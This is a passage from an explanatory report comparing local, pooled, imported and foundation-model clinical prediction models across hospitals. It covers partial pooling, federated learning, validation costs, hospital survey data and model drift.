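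The pooled model had an AUROC of 0.856 for any kidney injury, compared with 0.770 for the local models. For the most severe injuries, the figures were 0.911 and 0.821. No hospital's local model had the highest AUROC at any of the three levels of severity, although local models trailed only slightly at the largest hospitals. Five hospitals had too few cases to train a local model, and the pooled model had an AUROC above 0.80 at four of them.

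This result is surprising because the hospitals contributed about 1,900 operations each on average, and a quarter of the patients had a kidney injury. If predictors' effects varied between hospitals with a standard deviation of 0.1, the rough calculation in the previous section would put the crossover near 530 patients, so the average hospital should have done better with its own model. Either the effects vary less than that between heart surgery programmes, or these models needed more data than a simple regression does.

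A hospital can benefit from a small network. Going from one hospital to four gave about half the improvement of going from one to 23.

Kidney injury after heart surgery may suit a pooled model unusually well. The study's patients all had similar operations, 98% of them at academic hospitals. The most important predictor was the first creatinine measurement after surgery, and doctors diagnose kidney injury largely from a rise in creatinine. That relationship should be much the same everywhere, unlike what a calcium test indicates.

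Cao and colleagues found good calibration across all the hospitals combined, but didn't check it at each one. A model that predicts too many injuries at one hospital and too few at another can still look well calibrated on average. The pooled model had an AUROC of 0.882 at four hospitals outside the training data, but the study had no local models there to compare it with.

### Models that cross borders

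Few studies have compared local, pooled and imported models outside rich countries. *Artificial Intelligence for Neonatal and Perinatal Mortality Prevention*, a 2026 review of models that predict deaths around birth, found that 69.6% of studies used data from Europe and North America. Latin America and sub-Saharan Africa together supplied fewer than 15% of the training datasets.

A liver cancer study in *JHEP Reports* is a partial exception. Researchers from Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center, MIT and the health data company TriNetX developed LIRIC, a set of models that use routine records to estimate the risk of liver cancer within three years. TriNetX's *Your Clinical AI Works in the U.S.* summarises the results. A neural network trained on data from 64 American healthcare organisations had an AUROC of 0.93 there. At 29 organisations in Brazil, Colombia, Georgia, India and Taiwan, the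 unchanged model scored 0.84. Retraining it on data from those countries raised its AUROC to 0.92, and models trained only on those data reached 0.94.

The American model therefore seems to have been of little use as a starting point once the researchers had 5,992 cases from abroad. But the retrained models weren't local to any one hospital, because they combined data from five very different countries. These figures don't show whether a clinic in Colombia should train its own model or use the pooled one, which was also trained on data from Taiwan.

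TriNetX also has an interest in the conclusion that models need retraining, because it sells access to the data. Steven Kundrot, the executive who wrote the company's summary, co-wrote an earlier paper on the models with Jia, Gu and colleagues, *LIRIC predicts Hepatocellular Carcinoma risk in the diverse U.S. population*.

In two studies of intensive care, local models predicted better than imported ones. In *Transferability and interpretability of the sepsis prediction models* (2022), a model trained on American data had an AUROC of 0.86 at a Chinese hospital, compared with 0.92 for a local model and 0.93 for an American model adapted to local data. In *Toward generalizable and interpretable machine learning models in healthcare*, local models beat imported ones on all three intensive care tasks. When the researchers moved models that predict death from one hospital to the other, the AUROC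 fell by at least 0.06.

*Generalization, Cross-ICU Transfer, and Explainability of a Mortality and Time-to-Discharge Framework* (2026) reports the most extreme case. An American model that predicts death in intensive care scored 0.489 in Amsterdam, slightly worse than guessing, and 0.974 after the researchers retrained it there. The low score seems more likely to come from a mismatch in how the hospitals record their measurements than from such a large difference between the two countries in the signs of approaching death. Finding that mismatch might have restored much of the original model's performance. The 0.974 is less impressive than it sounds, because the model made these predictions close to the end of the stay, when death is much easier to predict.

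### Comparisons that mislead

Studies often report how much a model's AUROC falls at a new hospital, which can differ from how much that hospital would lose by using it instead of a local model. The Amsterdam UMC model had an AUROC of 0.765 at its own hospital and 0.692 at Maasstad, a fall of 0.073. Maasstad's own model scored 0.709 on the same patients, so Maasstad would lose 0.017 by using the imported one. The rest of the fall came from Maasstad's patients being harder to rank by risk, at least with these predictors.

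Even within one hospital, researchers sometimes test the models on different patients. Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues compared two models of antibiotic resistance at the Massachusetts centre, one trained only at Stanford and one pooled. The pooled model was trained on some of the centre's patients, so they could test it only on the rest, a median of 3,729 cultures. They tested the Stanford model on all the patients, a median of 18,869 cultures. They acknowledge that the patients don't match. Testing both models on the smaller group would have removed the mismatch.

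Other comparisons omit a model trained only on local data. *Rapid prediction of vancomycin-resistant Enterococcus faecium using MALDI-TOF mass spectrometry* (2026) describes models that identify resistant bacteria from laboratory measurements. Models trained only on outside data had AUROCs of 0.50 and 0.51 at the local hospital, and adding local data raised these to 0.83 and 0.82. Local data were therefore essential, but without a local-only model we can't tell whether the outside data contributed anything. Using more outside data made the combined model slightly worse.

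Small differences in AUROC are also hard to translate into decisions. At South Shore, the local model had an AUROC of 0.93 and the models with borrowed predictors had 0.91. At the same rate of false alarms, the local model caught 80% of admissions and the others caught 72% to 73%. With nearly 24,000 admissions a year, the difference is about five patients a day. The two imported models there differed much more in AUROC, 0.74 compared with 0.65, but the one with the lower AUROC caught slightly more admissions, 32% compared with 30%.

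AUROC can also stay the same while the predictions get worse. *ActiTect* (2026) describes a model that uses motion-sensor data to screen for a sleep disorder. Adding the developers' local patients to the pooled training data left the AUROC unchanged but worsened the Brier score, the average squared difference between predicted risks and actual outcomes.

*Machine Learning–Based Prediction Models for Different Clinical Risks in Different Hospitals* (Sun, 2022) tested models of delirium, sepsis and kidney injury on live data from three German hospitals. Local models had an average AUROC of 0.942, and models swapped between hospitals averaged 0.863. The study also reports net benefit, a more direct measure of whether a difference matters, for one pair of sepsis models. At a specialist heart and diabetes centre, the local model had a higher net benefit than one from a hospital in Stuttgart, even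 after the researchers had recalibrated both.

This is good evidence that recalibration couldn't make up for the imported model's weaker ranking at that hospital. But the average AUROCs are for predictions made on the day of discharge, when doctors have little use for them. At the end of the first day, the local models averaged only 0.831. The models also predicted the diagnosis codes each hospital assigned, so a local model could gain an advantage by learning its hospital's coding habits. Sun works for Dedalus, which makes the software for training these local models. The study didn't include a pooled model.

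## Can a model learn from many hospitals and still fit one?

A hospital can learn from other hospitals' patients without sharing a single model with them. Wiens and colleagues trained models for *Clostridium difficile* on patients from three hospitals but kept each hospital's own predictors. Other methods use the data to estimate how much each part of a model should vary between hospitals.

### Partial pooling

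Partial pooling estimates each coefficient as a compromise between the hospital's own estimate and the average across hospitals:

combined estimate = w × local estimate + (1 − w) × average estimate

w = t² / (t² + v/n)

As in the crossover calculation, t² is the variance of the true coefficient between hospitals, and v/n is the expected squared error of an estimate from n local patients. The local estimate's weight, w, is larger when hospitals differ more or when the hospital has more patients. If t and the average are known precisely, the compromise has an expected squared error of w × v/n, which is always smaller than that of either estimate alone.

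Suppose a predictor multiplies the odds of an outcome by 1.5 at the average hospital, but one hospital's own data suggest that it doubles them. The outcome occurs in 10% of patients, and t is 0.1. The table shows errors on the scale of the coefficient. On that scale, using the average alone gives a typical error of 0.1.

| Local patients | Weight on the local estimate | Combined effect on the odds | Typical error, local estimate alone | Typical error, partial pooling |
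| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 100 | 8% | × 1.54 | 0.33 | 0.096 |
| 300 | 21% | × 1.59 | 0.19 | 0.089 |
| 1,100 | 50% | × 1.73 | 0.10 | 0.071 |
| 4,400 | 80% | × 1.89 | 0.050 | 0.045 |
| 20,000 | 95% | × 1.97 | 0.024 | 0.023 |

At the crossover of 1,100 patients, the compromise has an error about 30% smaller than either estimate alone. It helps little far from the crossover, so a hospital with 100 patients could simply use the average, and one with 20,000 its own estimate.

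The formula can be applied to real data from *Developing more generalizable prediction models from pooled studies and large clustered data*, in which de Jong, Moons and colleagues combined 11 studies of patients with a suspected deep vein thrombosis, a blood clot that usually forms in the leg. On average, a history of cancer multiplied the odds of a clot by 2.7. In two of the studies the figure was much higher, at 5.4 and 4.8, but only the first estimate was fairly precise. The spread across the studies implies a t of about 0.36, so the formula gives the first estimate a weight of 73% and the second only 15%. Combining each estimate with the average gives 4.5 and 2.9.

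Each coefficient can have its own weight. With the predictors rescaled to a standard deviation of 1, t is roughly 0.10 for cancer, 0.07 for a swollen calf and 0.04 for recent surgery, so the crossovers are near 700, 1,200 and 4,200 patients. A hospital with 2,000 patients would therefore rely mostly on its own data for the effect of cancer and mostly on other hospitals' data for the effect of surgery.

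The intercept varied far more. For a patient with none of the three predictors, the expected risk at a new site ranged from 3% to 27%, so local data should dominate the intercept after fewer than about 100 patients. (These were separate studies with different designs, and hospitals in one country would probably differ less.)

Partial pooling needs many sites because the weights depend on t, and De Jong and colleagues warn that no available method estimates t reliably from fewer than ten sites. Partial pooling also can't adapt the model to a hospital that has no outcome data of its own. In that case n is zero, so the weight on local data is zero and the hospital gets the average model.

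### Choosing predictors that behave alike

A hospital without outcome data needs a model that depends as little as possible on where it is used. De Jong and colleagues try to build one with internal-external cross-validation, which leaves out one site at a time. Researchers mostly use this method to test a finished way of building a model, but here it also chooses the predictors:

1. Start with a basic model and a list of candidate predictors.
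2. Add one candidate, train the model on all sites but one, and measure its error at the site left out. Repeat this for every site and every candidate.
3. Give each candidate a score, λ × average error + (1 − λ) × spread of the errors between sites.
4. Keep the candidate with the lowest score, and continue until no addition lowers it.

With λ at 1, only average accuracy counts, and with λ at 0, only consistency does.

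For thrombosis, every version of the procedure raised the average AUROC from 0.68 to 0.81, apparently mostly by adding a blood test called D-dimer. Consistency improved much less. With the original three predictors, the calibration slope at a new site was expected to fall between 0.53 and 1.46. This range narrowed to 0.59–1.26 when the procedure optimized only average accuracy, and to 0.46–1.27 when it optimized only consistency. Optimizing only consistency therefore produced less consistent slopes than ignoring it, perhaps because the procedure measured squared error and not calibration. Every version also made the average risk at a new site harder to predict correctly.

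A second example, which used simulated data on an irregular heartbeat in 20 cohorts, shows the trade-off more clearly. The version built for average accuracy had an AUROC of 0.62 and an expected range of 0.46 to 0.75 at a new site. The version built for consistency averaged only 0.58, but its range was 0.51 to 0.65. Neither would be much use, but a hospital that couldn't test the model might prefer the second because it is unlikely to do worse than guessing. De Jong and colleagues doubt that any of these models would work at a new site without local updating.

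Naderalvojoud, Curtin and colleagues (2024), in *Towards global model generalizability*, had more success with a similar idea. They predicted which surgical patients would still be taking opioids long afterwards, using records from the United States, Britain, Finland and South Korea. Models did significantly better at other sites when the researchers chose predictors across sites rather than from the development site alone. The best model's AUROC still fell from 0.75 at its development site to an average of 0.69 at the others. Because they used data from the other sites to choose the predictors, the result may be too optimistic for a hospital that took no part.

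### Borrowing from similar hospitals

Partial pooling pulls every hospital's estimates towards the same average, which may suit none of them if hospitals fall into distinct groups. *A Multisite Super Learner for Survival Prediction with Limited Target-Site Data* (Bayly, Tripodis and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that can learn mainly from the hospitals most like the new one.

The Multi-Site Super Learner trains several types of model on each hospital's data separately and on the pooled data. It then averages the models' predictions, using the weights that best fit a small sample of patients from the new hospital. The method uses these patients mostly to choose among existing models, which takes far less data than training a good model from scratch.

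Bayly and colleagues tested this on five simulated hospitals with 1,500 patients each. Of the four that supplied training data, two resembled the new hospital and two didn't. The researchers measured the average squared error of the predicted survival curves:

- With no patients from the new hospital, the method gained nothing. When the hospitals differed most, its error was 0.103, compared with 0.080 for plain pooling.
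- With 25 to 150 local patients, its error never exceeded 0.035, while the error of plain pooling reached 0.082.
- With moderate differences and 25 local patients, its error was 0.016, compared with 0.028 for a purely local model. With 150 patients, the errors were 0.006 and 0.008.

The simulation favoured the new method. It always included two similar hospitals whose data the method could use, and the pooled model could barely adapt to the local hospital because the local patients were added to 6,000 others. Recalibrating the pooled model on the same local patients would have made the comparison fairer.

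The results on real patients were less clear. The data covered 1,850 people with mild cognitive impairment at ten American research centres, 29% of whom later developed dementia. With up to 100 patients from the new centre, the method beat plain pooling at six centres, roughly tied at three and did worse at one. The largest reported gain cut the error from about 0.141 with plain pooling to 0.124. Each test used only 30% of a centre's participants, or about 40 to 75 people.

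Bayly and colleagues' figures give only weak support for their claim that the method worked best where another centre had similar predictor effects. Of the two centres they cite as having a close match, one is among the three where the method tied. Of the two they cite as isolated, one is among the six where it won. Their similarity measure relies on separate regressions at each centre, some with only about 30 cases of dementia, so it may contain a lot of noise.

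Even a small local sample can take years to collect. For example, a clinic has to follow someone with mild impairment for several years to learn whether that person develops dementia.

### Learning together without sharing records

All these methods need data or models from many hospitals, and privacy rules often prevent hospitals from putting their records in one place. In federated learning, each hospital instead trains a copy of the model on its own patients and sends only the model's parameters to a central server. The server averages the parameters and returns the result for another round of training. The result is still a single shared model, so federated learning makes pooling easier without making the model fit any one hospital better.

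Burkhart, Solo and colleagues (2026), in *Federated generative event models for tokenized electronic health records*, tested this question on 122,251 intensive care stays in three American health systems: the University of Chicago (22,000), Northwestern Medicine (65,756) and Beth Israel Deaconess in Boston (34,495). They used the first 24 hours of each stay to predict 12 later events, including death, mechanical ventilation and dangerously low blood pressure.

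They pretrained their main models on sequences of events. The software turns a patient's record into a list of tokens, such as an order for a blood test, a result in the lowest tenth of values, or a transfer out of the emergency department. The model learns to predict the next token, much as a language model learns to predict the next word, so pretraining requires no separate outcome labels. Afterwards, the model can summarise any patient's record as a long list of numbers, which a simple logistic regression can use to predict a particular outcome.

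Burkhart and colleagues compared these models with ordinary logistic regression and with LightGBM, a widely used form of gradient-boosted trees. The table gives average AUROCs across the outcomes and health systems. The last two columns come from unrounded figures.

| Model | Trained at the same system | Trained at another system | Loss on transfer | Gain from combining all three systems' data |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
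| Logistic regression | 0.764 | 0.687 | 0.077 | 0.012 |
| LightGBM | 0.793 | 0.715 | 0.079 | 0.002 |
| Pretrained, standard training | 0.787 | 0.768 | 0.019 | 0.013 |
| Pretrained, extended training | 0.810 | 0.785 | 0.025 | 0.006 |

When transferred to another system, the pretrained models appear to lose at most about a third as much performance as LightGBM. But this comparison is probably unfair, because the researchers seem, from the description of the methods, to have fitted the final logistic regressions on patients from the system where they tested the model. If so, the transferred pretrained models used thousands of local outcomes (from 15,400 patients in Chicago), while the transferred LightGBM models used none. The comparison would then be between what this report calls adapted models and imported ones.

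The result would still be useful, because it would mean that a hospital can use a model trained elsewhere to summarize a patient's record, fit only the last step locally, and lose 0.025 in AUROC compared with training the whole model itself. It wouldn't show that the hospital can do without data on its own patients' outcomes.

Combining the data improved performance only slightly, although it gave Chicago more than five times as many training patients. With the extended model, AUROC rose by 0.004 at Chicago and by 0.009 at Northwestern, which already had the most data. Both changes are within the margin of error. All three systems were evidently large enough to train good models by themselves.

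Federated learning preserved most of the AUROC of centralised training, as Burkhart and colleagues conclude, but not the improvement over local models. With standard training, centralising the data raised the average AUROC by 0.013 over local models, and the better of the two averaging methods scored 0.010 to 0.019 below the centralised model. The federated model therefore did no better than the local ones overall. Its AUROC was 0.001 higher than the local model's in Chicago, 0.002 lower at Northwestern and 0.008 lower in Boston.

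Small hospitals could gain more. When the researchers reduced the number of local patients used for pretraining, a federated model from the other two systems did better than the local one. The local model caught up at about 3,000 patients, according to the paper's introduction, but the detailed results give only a figure of several thousand, which varied by system and measure. The five-bed intensive care unit in the earlier example would need more than nine years to collect 3,000 patients. The number needed could also be higher at a small hospital, which would have fewer patients for the last step as well as for pretraining.

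The study didn't report calibration. Clinical experts had also already converted all three systems' records to a common format, so a model could lose more performance when transferred between hospitals that record the same things in different ways.

### Continuing another hospital's training

A hospital can also take a model pretrained elsewhere and continue pretraining it on its own records. Guo, Fries and colleagues (2024) did this in *A multi-center study on the adaptability of a shared foundation model*, using a model that Stanford had pretrained on 2.57 million patients. They adapted it at a children's hospital in Toronto and at Beth Israel Deaconess, and tested it on eight outcomes such as death, readmission and abnormal blood results.

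| Model | Average AUROC, Toronto | Average AUROC, Boston |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Gradient-boosted trees, trained locally | 0.855 | 0.807 |
| Stanford model, only the last step fitted locally | 0.880 | 0.828 |
| Stanford model, pretraining continued locally | 0.901 | 0.848 |

Models pretrained from scratch at each hospital performed practically the same on average as those in the last row. Continuing to pretrain Stanford's model took 60% to 90% less local data to reach that level. But these hospitals had data on hundreds of thousands of patients, so the reduced amount still covered roughly 100,000 patients or more.

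Guo and colleagues also found that the adapted model needed only 128 labelled patients to match the average AUROC of trees trained on all the labelled data. Where possible, half of those patients had the outcome being predicted. Only 0.6% of the Toronto patients died in hospital, so collecting 64 deaths would take more than 11,000 admissions. The hospital would also need patients to tune and check the model, and the study didn't reduce that number.

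Local trees performed best at both hospitals for one outcome, a stay of at least a week. This outcome was by far the most common, so there was plenty of data to learn from, and it depends heavily on how a hospital operates.

Nicora, Negri and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-continental generalizability of EHR foundation model*, later used the same Stanford model, unchanged, to summarise patient records at a hospital in Pavia, Italy. They then trained models on 80% of the local data to predict length of stay. The best of these explained 70.5% of the variation (on a logarithmic scale), compared with 68.5% for the best model based on simple counts of the codes in each record. In rehabilitation and oncology, the counts did slightly better.

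Part of the difficulty was that the researchers could match 98% of the diagnosis codes to codes in the Stanford model, but only 36% of the drug codes. This may also have made the simple models less accurate, because they too lost at least some of the unmatched codes. The Stanford model did seem to help more when conditions changed. Among patients admitted after the pandemic began, models trained on earlier data explained 65% of the variation when they used its summaries and 61% when they used counts.

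Nicora and colleagues conclude that hospitals can deploy such models "with minimal local infrastructure". But their own project needed about 65,000 local admissions for training and careful conversion of the hospital's records. They also consider the errors too large for clinical use.

### General-purpose language models

A language model trained on ordinary text isn't limited to a fixed list of medical codes, so it can read a record from any hospital once software replaces the codes with their names. In *Large language models are powerful electronic health record encoders*, Hegselmann, von Arnim and colleagues (2026) used the open model Qwen3-Embedding-8B to summarise records converted this way, then fitted logistic regressions to the summaries.

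| Summary of the record | Average AUROC, Stanford patients | Average AUROC, UK Biobank |
| --- | --- | --- |
| General-purpose language model | 0.769 | 0.751 |
| Stanford's pretrained model | 0.769 | 0.736 |
| Counts of codes, with gradient-boosted trees | 0.777 | 0.708 |

The language model had never been trained on Stanford's private records, but it did as well there as the model that had. It slightly outperformed that model in UK Biobank, a research study where only 16% of the codes in participants' records matched the Stanford model's. When the researchers restricted the language model to those codes, its AUROC fell to 0.743, so about half of its lead came from using the other codes. The language model took almost 22 hours to process the Stanford records, compared with six minutes for Stanford's model.

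All three approaches needed labelled patients from the population in question. Hegselmann and colleagues also asked a related model, Qwen3-8B, to predict directly whether a patient would have the outcome, without any training examples. Its AUROC was 0.611, compared with 0.733 for the language model's summaries with 128 labelled examples of each kind. Qwen3-8B is small by current standards, and a leading model might do considerably better, but its predicted risks would still need checking against local outcomes.

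The advantage of pretraining also shrank as the amount of labelled data grew. On the Stanford patients, the simple counts often caught up once there were 64 or 128 labelled examples. In UK Biobank, they were best at predicting whether someone would be admitted to hospital, but far behind at predicting new diagnoses (0.634, versus 0.743 for the language model). Many of those diseases were rare, so even a study of 387,464 people provided few cases for training.

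### What scale can replace

The largest of these projects comes from Epic, the company behind the sepsis model. Waxler, Blazek and colleagues (2025), in *Generative Medical Event Models Improve with Scale*, pretrained a family of models called Comet on 118 million patients from 310 health systems. Comet simulates many possible futures for a patient and estimates the risk of an event as the share of simulations in which it occurs. For example, if the patient is readmitted within 30 days in 12 of 60 simulations, the predicted risk of 30-day readmission is 20%.

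Comet does not need separate training for each outcome it predicts. On most of 78 tasks, it matched or beat task-specific models trained on the histories of up to five million patients. Its AUROC for readmission was 0.770, compared with 0.717 for the best of those models. Larger versions of Comet performed consistently better, and on most tasks the gains showed no sign of levelling off.

This is strong evidence that scale improves predictions on average, but weak evidence about any single hospital. Waxler and colleagues set aside a random 10% of patients for testing, so the test patients came from the same health systems as the training patients. They didn't report results by hospital or test the model at a health system outside the pool. The rival models were also trained on pooled data, so we don't know how Comet would compare with a good local model.

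More data from more hospitals make the average estimate more precise but don't change t², the real variation between hospitals. The formula for partial pooling therefore suggests that once the pool is large, making it ten times larger barely changes how many local patients a hospital needs before its own data should get half the weight.

A larger model can move that point only if it explains some of the variation. Comet's vocabulary has no token for the hospital, but a patient's record contains clues to local practice, such as how often staff repeat a test. Pike's intensive care models seem to have learned to use such clues when trained on data from many hospitals. The small transfer losses that Burkhart and colleagues found also suggest that models can do this, unless local outcomes explain those small losses.

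So far, training on many hospitals has mostly delayed the point at which a hospital needs its own data. For rare outcomes that point may never come, because few hospitals will ever see enough cases for a local model to match the larger one. For common outcomes that depend on how a hospital works, such as long stays, a simple local model can still predict better. Training on more patients also doesn't reduce the work of checking a model, because a hospital needs the same number of local outcomes to measure its calibration whether it was trained on 500 patients or 118 million.

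## Who can build, check and maintain local models?

A large pretrained model can reduce how much local data a hospital needs, but someone at the hospital still has to collect outcomes, check the predictions and notice when they go wrong. Research teams did this work in the studies that compared local and shared models. Most hospitals have no such team, and this limits the models they can use safely.

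### What a local model requires

A hospital that trains its own model has to do at least five things:

- **Map its data.** Staff find each predictor in the electronic record, reconcile units and codes, and make sure that the same information will be available when the model runs.
- **Label outcomes.** Staff decide what counts as the outcome and work out which past patients had it.
- **Train and test the model.** After a test on later patients, the hospital can run the model in silent mode, which means that the software records predictions without showing them to clinicians.
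- **Put it into use.** Programmers connect the model to the record system, and clinicians agree on how to respond to it.
- **Maintain it.** Somebody monitors the predictions and retrains the model when they deteriorate.

A hospital that imports a model avoids training one but little other work, because it still needs data mapped to the model's inputs to run it and labelled outcomes to check it.

Choosing which outcome to use as a training label can be difficult. *Systematic review and longitudinal analysis of implementing Artificial Intelligence*, which covers models that predict clinical deterioration, found that five of 12 research groups considered transfer to intensive care a poor choice, because admission criteria may differ between hospitals.

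Published costs are scarce. Sendak, Balu and Schulman (2017) report in *Barriers to Achieving Economies of Scale in Analysis of EHR Data* that Duke University's health system spent $217,138 to validate one tool and build it into clinical work. The tool identifies patients with chronic kidney disease who should see a specialist. Sendak and colleagues estimated that repeating the development and validation in every American multihospital system would cost $38.8 million.

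*Cost-Benefit Analysis of Preventing Acute Care Use in Oncology Patients* assumes higher costs for a model that predicts which cancer patients will need urgent hospital care: $1 million for the first year, $200,000 a year for maintenance after that, and $112,765 a year for the clinicians who act on the predictions. The total is about $2.7 million over six years. The study still projects a profit in the first year, but it counts 119 prevented events a year, or 35% of all 339 patients flagged, so it seems to assume that every flagged patient would otherwise have needed urgent care.

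Most economic studies leave out much of this spending. In a review of 117 economic evaluations of AI, only 28% reported the cost of implementation and 57% the cost of operation (cited in Wang and Wang, 2026, *Hidden labor, monitoring, and exit burdens after hospital operational AI deployment*).

Checking a model costs less than building one, but it can take a long time. For *Considerations in the reliability and fairness audits of predictive models*, Lu, Sattler and colleagues (2022) spent 115 person-hours over eight to ten months auditing two models at Stanford, Epic's end-of-life index and Stanford's own model of death within a year. Waiting to see which patients died would have taken even longer, so they asked doctors whether they would be surprised if a patient died within a year (two years in primary care).

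Among general hospital patients, Stanford's model flagged 69% of those whose death would not have surprised their doctor, compared with 20% for Epic's. This difference does not clearly favor the local model, because Lu and colleagues used an alert threshold of 25% for Stanford's model and 45% for Epic's. The doctors could also see the Stanford model's flags in the record but not Epic's scores, and seeing the flags may have influenced their answers.

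### What American hospitals do now

Paige Nong and colleagues published the best-known survey results in *Health Affairs* in January 2025. As McDill (2025), in *New study analyzes hospitals’ use of AI-assisted predictive tools*, reports, they analysed answers from 2,425 American hospitals in 2023, and 65% of the hospitals used predictive models. Fierce Healthcare's *Not enough hospitals are testing their predictive AI models for accuracy, bias* gives more detail on the hospitals that did:

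- Nearly 80% used models from the company that supplies their electronic records, 59% used models from other companies and 54% used models they had developed themselves. Many used more than one source, but 24% relied entirely on their record supplier.
- 61% had evaluated their models for accuracy on their own data, and 44% had evaluated them for bias.

Hospitals that developed their own models were more likely to evaluate them, probably because the two jobs take similar skills. Hospitals with high operating margins and those in a larger health system were also more likely to evaluate their models. According to the Association of Health Care Journalists' *Hospitals don’t always test AI for accuracy and bias, study says* (2025), Nong and colleagues suggest that other hospitals may skip evaluation because of its cost, a lack of technical staff or a belief that nobody requires it.

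Using the same survey, Chang, Owusu-Mensah and colleagues (2025) found in *Hospital Trends in the Use, Evaluation, and Governance of Predictive AI, 2023-2024* that 80% of hospitals had tested at least a few of their models for accuracy in 2023, and 63% had tested all or most. It would therefore be wrong to conclude that 39% of these hospitals tested nothing. By 2024, the figures had risen to 82% and 71%.

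Their 2024 results show how much depends on whether a hospital belongs to a system.

| | Independent hospitals | Hospitals in a system |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Use predictive models | 37% | 86% |
| Among users: have self-developed models | 23% | 55% |
| Among users: test accuracy of all or most models locally | 41% | 76% |
| Among users: monitor all or most models after introducing them | 38% | 62% |

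Multiplying the first two rows suggests that about 9% of independent hospitals use a self-developed model, compared with 47% of hospitals in systems. Size matters much less. Among hospitals that use predictive models, 46% of those with fewer than 100 beds have self-developed ones, compared with 53% of the largest. A small hospital can presumably get such a model from its parent system, but the model may be local only to the system and based mostly on patients at the system's larger hospitals.

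The newest survey, from 2025, shows a similar divide. Richwine, Everson and Nong (2026), in *Generative AI adoption is more widespread than predictive AI at US hospitals*, found that 69% of hospitals used predictive AI. Among those, hospitals that belonged to a system were 43 percentage points more likely to have self-developed predictive models, after adjustment for size, ownership and other characteristics. Hospitals with an operating margin in the top fifth were 15 points more likely to have them. The 69% doesn't mean that use has fallen since 2024, because the 2025 figure includes tools outside the record system and counts hospitals that answered "don't know" as non-users.

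Even these figures may overstate how many hospitals train models. Richwine and colleagues suspect that most "self-developed" AI, including generative tools, is commercial software that hospitals have modified.

### Which choice is fairer to small hospitals?

If good practice required every hospital to train its own model, many would have none. Mark Sendak, who worked on the Duke kidney tool, estimates in Fierce Healthcare's *‘I wish we could be more optimistic’* that at least 90% to 95% of the 1,600 community health centres and more than 6,000 hospitals in America lack the necessary expertise and infrastructure. His estimate is an informed guess rather than a survey result, but Healthcare Dive also reports that many providers serving poor patients employ no data scientists.

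Hospitals that cannot build their own model may still be able to use a shared one. *Two Singapore public healthcare AI applications for national screening programs* describes a prediction model that staff used in every inpatient ward of Singapore's public hospitals to help find patients who needed support after discharge. Singapore is a favourable case because it is small and has a national record system. But the pooled model of kidney injury after heart surgery also ranked patients well at most of the American hospitals that had too few cases to train their own.

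The opposing worry is that developers build shared models on data from wealthy hospitals and sell them to poorer ones with different patients. Nong makes this argument about rural hospitals that buy models "off the shelf". *Managing a “responsibility vacuum” in AI monitoring and governance in healthcare* (Owens, Griffen and Damaraju, 2025) cites a review of diagnostic algorithms in which 71% of the studies used patients from California, Massachusetts or New York, and 34 states contributed no data. A legal expert interviewed for the paper said that developers have "no idea how well" their models work at a small health centre in Idaho.

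Unrepresentative training data are a reason to expect a model to fail, but they don't prove that it will. There is some direct evidence. A readmission model lost accuracy when researchers moved it from an academic hospital to a safety-net hospital, and models moved from a network's main site to its smaller ones became less well calibrated. Models can also perform poorly at large hospitals. The Epic sepsis models were least accurate at ranking patients by risk at some of the hospitals with the most complicated cases.

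Both sides have a good point, but neither shows that a small hospital should train its own model. Checking and recalibrating a shared model is usually more realistic, though it is hardest for the hospitals that most need to do it.

Outside help could solve part of the problem. In testimony to the Senate Finance Committee, Sendak (2024) called for public investment like the federal programmes that spread electronic records and paid for support centres in places with few resources. Nong wants policymakers to help poorer hospitals acquire and evaluate models, according to Tradeoffs' *Lots of Hospitals Using AI, Few Testing for Bias* (2025). A regional centre could combine results from similar small hospitals to get enough outcomes for a meaningful test.

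### Should local tests replace external validation?

Youssef and colleagues want local testing to become the standard everywhere. In *External validation of AI models in health should be replaced*, they propose "recurring local validation". A hospital would first test a model on its past records, then run it in silent mode and fine-tune it on the data collected during that period. The hospital would then repeat the test regularly for as long as it used the model.

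Advocates of local testing mainly argue that researchers usually choose outside datasets because they are available, whereas a hospital needs to know how well a model works for its own patients. A local test can also measure whether clinicians act on an alert and whether it disrupts their work. These depend on the staff, so two hospitals can get different benefits from identical predictions.

This is a strong case for local testing but a weaker one for abandoning external validation. A hospital can't run every available model in silent mode, so it needs results from elsewhere to decide which ones to try. Those results can also show that a model depends on something specific to the hospital where it was developed. Even Van Calster and colleagues, who doubt that a model can ever be validated once and for all, want more and better validation studies. Marconi and Cabitza (2025) also defend external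 validation as a way to estimate how a model performs in varied conditions.

Small hospitals also have few patients on whom to retest a model each year. If 10% of patients die at the five-bed intensive care unit in the earlier example, a year's data on a model with a true AUROC of 0.80 would give a 95% confidence interval from about 0.71 to 0.89. The annual test might therefore not detect a substantial decline in the model's performance.

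Repeating the work at every hospital also duplicates effort, and Sendak and colleagues described this kind of duplication as a failure of the current system. If each of 6,000 hospitals spent 115 hours on an audit like Stanford's, the work would occupy about 345 people full-time for a year. That total isn't enormous, but it would cover only two models per hospital, and most hospitals don't have people who can do the work.

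Hospitals also have no agreed procedure to follow. *Beyond Model Development in Healthcare AI*, a 2026 review, lists questions researchers still have to answer, including which results should trigger action and how to check calibration when outcomes are rare or arrive late.

### When predictions get worse over time

A model that passes its first local test can still deteriorate over time, which researchers call drift. The University of Pennsylvania's health system uses an algorithm to predict which cancer patients are likely to die and remind doctors to discuss those patients' wishes with them. A routine check found that the algorithm had become, during the covid-19 pandemic, 7 percentage points worse at predicting deaths, according to KFF Health News' *Health Care AI, Intended To Save Money*.

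Drift isn't always this large, but a hospital can't know in advance how much its model will drift. *A framework for safe, ethical, and trustworthy AI deployment and integration* cites a tool for diagnosing covid-19 whose AUROC stayed around 0.70 for 19 weeks, varying between 0.66 and 0.74.

Some checks don't require outcomes. Staff can catch a new laboratory machine or a broken data feed within days by tracking how often a predictor is missing or whether its average has suddenly changed. These checks only detect changes in the case mix or in how data are recorded. If a new treatment lowers the risk of patients whose records look the same as before, the hospital has to wait for their outcomes to find out.

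Owens and colleagues interviewed 21 experts and found that even large academic centres monitored their models irregularly, often because nobody was clearly responsible for it. One expert described a laboratory system that had produced wrong results for six months before a researcher happened to notice. The chief medical informatics officer at another institution said it had checked nothing five years earlier and had then started with one check a year.

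Regular monitoring needs permanent staff. Nigam Shah asks in *Scientific American* whether AI would be viable if it improved care but raised the cost of that care by 20%. *Clinical AI Beyond Development*, another 2026 review, found little direct evidence so far on how well live monitoring works.

The vendor of a shared model could notice a problem sooner than any single hospital if it receives results from hundreds of them. A hospital with its own model has to find every problem itself.

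### When a successful alert looks like a failure

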